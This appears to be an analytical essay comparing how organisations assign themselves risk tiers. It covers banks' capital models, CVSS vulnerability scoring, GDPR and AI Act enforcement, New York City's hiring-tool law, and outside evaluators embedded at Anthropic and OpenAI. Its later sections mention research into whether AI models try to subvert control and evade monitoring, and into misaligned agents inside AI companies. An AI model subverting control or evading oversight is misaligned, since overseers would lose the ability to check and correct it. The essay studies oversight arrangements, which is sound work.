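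There is no agreed figure for how much of the variation real differences explain. The Basel Committee said in 2013 that they explain "most" of it. GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA* reports an earlier EBA finding that differences in balance sheets and regulation left half of the variation unexplained. The headline overstates the finding, because the unexplained half could also include real differences that the EBA had not measured. Studies that count how many systems each organisation calls high-risk have the same problem.

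National supervisors told the EBA that they considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they judged 10–13% of estimates to be too low without good reason, and rarely judged more than 5% to be too high. This suggests that banks err more often towards low estimates, which cost them less. However, supervisors are legally required to look for estimates that are too low, so they may be better at finding those.

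### Honest disagreement and self-serving estimates

Two banks can honestly disagree about how risky a borrower is. To test whether financial incentives also affected banks' risk estimates, Plosser and Santos used syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the same sum to the same company. They had confidential data from 15 very large banks on almost 15,000 loans in the United States between 2010 and 2013.

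The most optimistic bank's estimates of the probability of default were on average 25% below the median of the estimates reported for the same loan, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. On average, only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. When two banks report, the median is halfway between their estimates, so each bank appears to deviate by only half of the gap between them.

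Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. If a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average. These are the banks that benefit most from a lower requirement, but there are innocent explanations too, and the study tested several:

| Innocent explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some banks are always more relaxed about risk | Compare each bank with itself over time | Its estimates were still lower when its capital was lower |
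| Some banks join only the loans they consider safe | Account for how many loans each bank joins | The link with capital remained |
| The estimate reflects everything the bank knows | Compare it with the interest rate the bank charges | Estimates from banks with less capital explained less of the rate |

The last test is the most revealing because a bank has to form a view of the borrower to set an interest rate, and it loses money if that view is too optimistic. If the bank's report to the regulator predicts that rate poorly, the bank has probably left something out of the report. The link with capital was also stronger for large and risky loans, where a lower estimate saves more, and weaker for publicly traded borrowers, whose finances outsiders can check.

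The banks were compared with each other, not with actual defaults, so the results don't show which bank was right. They also don't show that anyone deliberately falsified a number.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, could test that with German data. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so for a time some loans to a company came under a bank's own model while others still had standard risk weights. The company's real chance of default was the same either way. If banks were making honest mistakes, there would be little reason for the mistakes to depend on which rules applied.

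Banks' risk estimates did depend on the capital rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a Cato Institute summary of the research, reports that estimates for the same firm in the same year were lower and less accurate where the bank's own model determined its capital requirement. Interest rates on those loans were higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk. An earlier version of the research, by Behn and colleagues, found that the models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Underreporting was greater among banks that had more to gain from it.

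Incentives explain only part of the disagreement. Firestone and Rezende compared nine large US banks in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) and also found large differences on the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Much of the spread must come from how banks judged particular borrowers. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes disagreement between banks to differences in models and private information as well as incentives.

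### A limit on how low the estimate can go

*Variability in risk-weighted assets* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how excessive differences between banks' requirements undermined trust in the whole system during the global financial crisis. One of the Basel Committee's responses was the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with only the standard approaches. It must then use the higher of the first total and a percentage of the second (72.5% once the floor is fully phased in).

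Here are three invented banks, with amounts in billions of euros:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total from its own models | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Floor | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Total it must use | 72.5 | 72.5 | 85 |
| Capital at 8% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Bank A would need only €4.8 billion without the floor. The floor means that it gains nothing from reporting 60 instead of 70. Bank C still has a reason to lower its estimates, because the floor doesn't affect it until its total falls to 72.5. Since the floor applies to the total, a bank can still offset a very low estimate in one part of its business with higher ones elsewhere.

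The floor makes Banks A and B look equally risky. If A's customers really are safer, the floor hides that difference and gives A less reason to seek out safe customers. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found a similar trade-off when a single European supervisor took over from national ones. The new supervisor treated banks more equally, but the banks' models became less informative.

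The AI Act already sets a very low minimum of this kind by requiring providers to document and register exempted systems. Lawmakers could raise that minimum, for example by requiring records of results for every tool with a listed use, whatever tier its provider chooses. A wrong classification would then save the provider less and leave some evidence.

### How people score software flaws

Companies find more security flaws in their software than they can fix at once, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which to fix first. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The fifth is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The last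 three concern how badly an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services.

Each answer has a number, and a formula combines the numbers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

Changing a single answer can change the band. Some flaws let anyone on the internet easily take full control of a program without an account. Such a flaw scores 9.8 (critical) if no one else has to do anything, but 8.8 (high) if a user first has to click on something. Changing the attacker's position from "network" to "local" in the second case lowers the score to 7.8, which is still high.

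Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score flaws from short descriptions. Each person scored four of the study's eight flaws. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% of the assessors said an attacker would exploit it over the network, and 30% said locally. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% said locally and 40% said over the network. The official guidance supports the majority in both cases.

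The minority had a reasonable argument, because a malicious PDF usually arrives by email but does its damage when somebody opens it on their own computer. Assessors who agreed on these facts could still disagree about whether the question referred to the file's arrival or its opening. Questions about the "direct interaction" of an AI system cause the same difficulty.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one of their four severity ratings. Individual ratings may have changed much less often, since an independent 25% chance of change for each rating would produce about the same figure. Even so, a company that repeats an assessment with the same employee and the same facts could easily get a different result. Some of the disagreement between companies is probably this kind of noise rather than an effect of their incentives or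 cultures.

Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with the questions than with the assessor's experience or knowledge of the guidance. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, however, found that experience improved accuracy. Better training may therefore help somewhat, but it cannot replace rewriting questions that experienced people answer differently. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in late 2023, dropped the question about whether damage can spread, which many experts had found hard to answer.

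The study probably overstates everyday disagreement. The researchers chose questions that experts had called troublesome, and participants worked alone, although they said an assessment at work usually involves about ten people. However, 30% of participants had never read the official documentation. Most (85%) considered the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Even a rough score can help a team with a thousand flaws decide where to start, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether a legal duty applies.

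### Standard test cases for AI tiers

Standard test cases are feasible for legal categories such as those in the AI Act. The final Act still has no identical-case test. A regulator could run one regularly by giving providers and law firms the same set of perhaps forty product files. A panel of experts would agree on reference answers for the clear cases and leave the disputed ones open.

The experience of banks and security researchers suggests some details:

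- A pilot round would show where the files are unclear, so that nobody mistakes a badly written file for a disagreement about the law, as with the currency contracts.
- Some cases should return months later under another product name, to measure how often an organisation disagrees with itself.
- The regulator should publish all the answers, with the organisations' names removed if necessary, so that a few outlying firms stay visible.
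- Participation should be compulsory. European banks have to take part in the EBA's exercises by law, and many still left out the optional-looking parts. Volunteers would mostly be firms that already take classification seriously.

Showing firms how their answers compare is risky. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start to report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe, and AI providers could do the same. Comparing firms' answers with the panel's, as well as with each other, would help to detect this.

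Providers have no money at stake in a test, so a provider might classify the candidate-ranking tool in the file correctly but still call its own product a database. To detect this, researchers could adapt the interest-rate test by comparing what a provider tells the regulator with what it says when it has the opposite incentive. For example, a vendor might tell customers that its software "finds your best hires" but tell the regulator that it only organises files. Researchers could check whether such discrepancies are larger where the high-risk duties would cost the vendor more.

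For frontier models, the test would have to work differently, because developers use different thresholds. Each developer could receive the same test results for an unnamed model and decide which of its own thresholds the model had reached and which safeguards to apply. The answers would show how developers interpret evidence, but not how well they collect it.

### Finding out who was right

Banks can eventually check their estimates against actual defaults. If a bank expects 1% of 10,000 similar loans to default in a year, but sees 200 defaults year after year instead of about 100, its estimate is too low. The Basel Committee (2016) made this comparison for 35 banks' loans to households and small firms. Averaged across the banks, the estimated chances of default were reasonably close to the actual rates, but individual banks' estimates were much further off, partly because of local conditions.

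Severe AI harms provide much less evidence. Suppose one assessor expects a certain kind of system to cause a disaster once in 1,000 years of use, and another expects one every 200 years. Over 100 years of combined use, such as twenty systems running for five years each, the chance of seeing no disaster is about 90% if the first assessor is right and 61% if the second is. A record without disasters would therefore do little to show which assessor is right, even though their estimates differ fivefold. Banks have the same difficulty assessing governments, which rarely default, and the Basel Committee found that banks disagreed most about them.

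Other AI harms may be common but hard to see. A bank knows when a borrower stops paying, but when a ranking tool wrongly puts an applicant at the bottom of the list, usually neither the applicant nor the employer finds out. Employers could get some evidence of such errors by having recruiters assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the ranking.

Even good data on harm wouldn't settle every question about tiers. A candidate-ranking tool that has never treated anyone unfairly is still high-risk under the AI Act, because the tier depends on what the tool is for. Two providers who disagree about a legal category need an answer from a regulator or a court.

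## Outside checks on self-assigned tiers

An outsider can correct a tier only after learning about it. In several of these frameworks, an organisation that assigns itself the higher tier must report it to someone, but a regulator may never contact one that chooses the lowest tier.

### Consultation and fines in data protection

Under Article 36 of the GDPR, a controller whose data protection impact assessment still shows a high risk must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to respond, plus six more if the processing is complex, and it can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it gives written advice and can restrict or ban the processing.

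This check happens before anyone is harmed, but the controller's own score triggers it. If the retailer with the CV-ranking software settles on 12 instead of 16, the authority will not be sent the score and would have to find out from a complaint, an inspection or a newspaper.

A controller that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines can be far smaller. In 2019, Sweden's authority fined the school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (roughly €20,000) for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils over three weeks. It found that the board had no valid legal basis, had done an inadequate risk assessment and should have consulted the authority first. In 2020, Finland's authority fined Kymen Vesi, a water company, €16,000 for tracking employees through their vehicles without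 doing a DPIA.

These cases were easy to classify. The Swedish trial combined biometric data, children, monitoring and a new technology, so it met at least four of the nine criteria for high risk. Decisions like these show other controllers that the duty is enforced, but they offer little guidance on a project that clearly meets one criterion and arguably meets two more.

### Registration and reclassification under the AI Act

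The AI Act gives authorities more to check. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty, so authorities can look up exempted systems in the EU database and demand the providers' full written assessments. Entries for law enforcement, migration and biometrics are in a non-public section, so outsiders can't check exemptions in some of the most sensitive areas.

Article 80 sets out what an authority does if it doubts an exemption:

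1. It evaluates the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk duties and can set a deadline.
3. If people use the system in other countries too, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. The provider must correct every affected system it has sold in the EU, and faces a fine if it does not.

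The Act also provides for a fine if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake is first ordered to do what it should have done from the start. A provider that is unsure therefore has little to lose by starting with the lower tier, as long as its written reasoning looks sincere.

No authority appears to have reclassified a system so far. The high-risk rules for listed uses don't apply yet, so the lack of reclassifications isn't evidence that providers classify well.

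Article 80 doesn't apply if a provider has decided that its system has no listed use. An authority could still investigate the system under its general powers, but it would have no database entry to start from.

Authorities could estimate how many registered exemptions are wrong by checking a small random sample. The Commission once estimated that the registration duty would affect 1,485 companies. If authorities checked one exempted system at each of 74 companies (5%) and one in five exemptions was wrong, they would find about 15 errors and could estimate the error rate among all registered exemptions at 20%, plus or minus about nine percentage points. Checks prompted only by complaints would correct some tiers but would not provide such an estimate.

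### Whether 27 countries would agree

Each EU member state appoints its own market surveillance authorities, and any of them can examine a system sold in its country. National regulators have applied the same EU law differently before. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. Its counterparts in other member states enforce the same law but issued no such order, and the authorities then set up a joint task force.

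Under the AI Act, if a provider ignores an authority's order and the authority restricts the product, other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. Otherwise, it stands. This procedure starts only when an authority acts against a system, so if an authority examines a doubtful exemption and accepts it, the others have no restriction to object to.

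Because a correction applies across the EU, the strictest authority that examines a system can determine its tier everywhere. Suppose a system is exempt, and each of 27 authorities has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If all of them examined it, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would try to reclassify it. But few authorities will examine any one system, so its tier may depend more on which country's authority examines it first. Nobody has tested how far the authorities agree. A set of standard test cases for firms could also be given to the authorities, and probably should be given to them first.

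### Silence under New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to tell anyone. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a human conclusion.

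In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The roughly 95% of employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, because an employer with no covered tool has nothing to publish. The 18 reports would mean that 23% of employers using covered tools complied if 20% of the 391 used them, and about 90% if only 5% did. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

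The independent auditor doesn't solve this problem, since the employer hires one only after deciding that the law applies.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints about these tools in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know when an employer has used one. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law, they found at least 17 potential cases, though some of these may turn out to be lawful.

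A city could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a one-line statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, with a reason. Not filing would then be a violation, and it would be easier to prove that a statement was false than that one had been wrongly omitted.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have voluntarily invited outsiders to test their models. This testing used to concentrate on the finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the safety evaluator Apollo Research argues that testing at that stage is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, not just on the model.

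Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

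OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, are narrower. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
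|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
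| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The rules on conversations matter as much as the rules on documents, because an employee can tell an evaluator which question to ask. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees the company has approved beforehand. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another condition, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

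Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Whether the evaluator can judge the tier

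OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their announced subjects don't include whether a model is High or Critical, which is the question most relevant to consistency. Outside teams do test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI describes those tests as a supplement to its own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, and the company decides the tier itself.

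METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, including a private version, and published its own assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both descriptions are defensible, but they give different impressions of how close the company was to its threshold. Nobody outside the company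 could have noticed the difference without seeing the private report.

An evaluator can also agree with a tier and reject the argument for it. When METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the same section, it accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached its conclusion partly from its own tests. This kind of review is useful because a weak method that happens to give the right tier for one model may give the wrong tier for a later one.

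METR can't change the tier, however. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR can only publish its disagreement.

### Reviews of compliance

Another proposal is for outsiders to check whether a company follows its own framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out options for who would do the review, what reviewers would see, how they would judge compliance and how much they would publish. Each option has a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company could start with a light review. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, and they list security risks, cost and damage to reputation as the main drawbacks.

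A reviewer of this kind could check whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised, or whether its Safety Advisory Group saw the results before the release. These questions are easier to answer than whether help for a novice was "meaningful", and reviewers would probably agree on them more often.

Compliance reviews would do little for consistency between companies, though. Anthropic could follow a policy with no cyber threshold, OpenAI could follow one with two, and both would pass. To compare the companies, one assessor has to apply the same standard to all of them. METR came close to this in a pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies, but a similar exercise could assess capability thresholds.

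### Cost and independence

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person, on one threshold at one company. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but few people are qualified to do it. A small vendor of CV software could not afford anything similar, which is a good reason for authorities to check only a sample of such vendors.

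Independence is harder to secure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to step aside. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

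METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, and Transluce isn't accepting any from OpenAI. This removes one kind of dependence, but an evaluator that needs access for its next report still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. METR has nonetheless publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and questioned its finding on a threshold. Neither criticism prevented a product launch, so it is unclear how the arrangement would hold up if one did. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

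A law could guarantee evaluators access and let someone other than the developer choose them. Without such a law, having several evaluators helps a little, because a developer that dismissed one would have to explain why to the others.

### Confidentiality

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same.

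Anthropic's terms for outside reviews have loosened over time. The company could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms Anthropic announced in October limit redactions to categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified.

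Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is some improvement if the evaluator is independent, but nobody else can check its reasoning. Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which is a partial remedy. A government body with a duty of secrecy would be a better recipient, because it isn't part of the organisation under review.

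### When the outside assessors disagree

An outside assessor may be no more reliable than the organisation it checks. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. So even with access to the company's internal data, METR couldn't say firmly whether the pace of progress had doubled.

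Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. Anthropic had written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers could at least see that the disagreement depended on a figure close to two and on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which METR guessed was about 80%.

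A second assessor can reduce the number of high-risk systems missed, even if it makes as many errors as the first. Suppose a provider and an authority each miss 20% of high-risk systems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and either can raise the tier, only 4% of high-risk systems are missed, but 19% of harmless ones are wrongly flagged. If the authority works only from the provider's description, it will tend to miss the same systems, and the share missed could be closer to 20%. An authority that tries the product itself, or talks to the people who use it, such as recruiters, is more likely to catch what the provider missed.

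Someone also has to settle any remaining disagreement between an organisation and its outside reviewer. A provider can challenge a data protection or market surveillance authority in court, and the court's ruling will also bind later providers. Anthropic makes the final decision when it disagrees with METR about a threshold.
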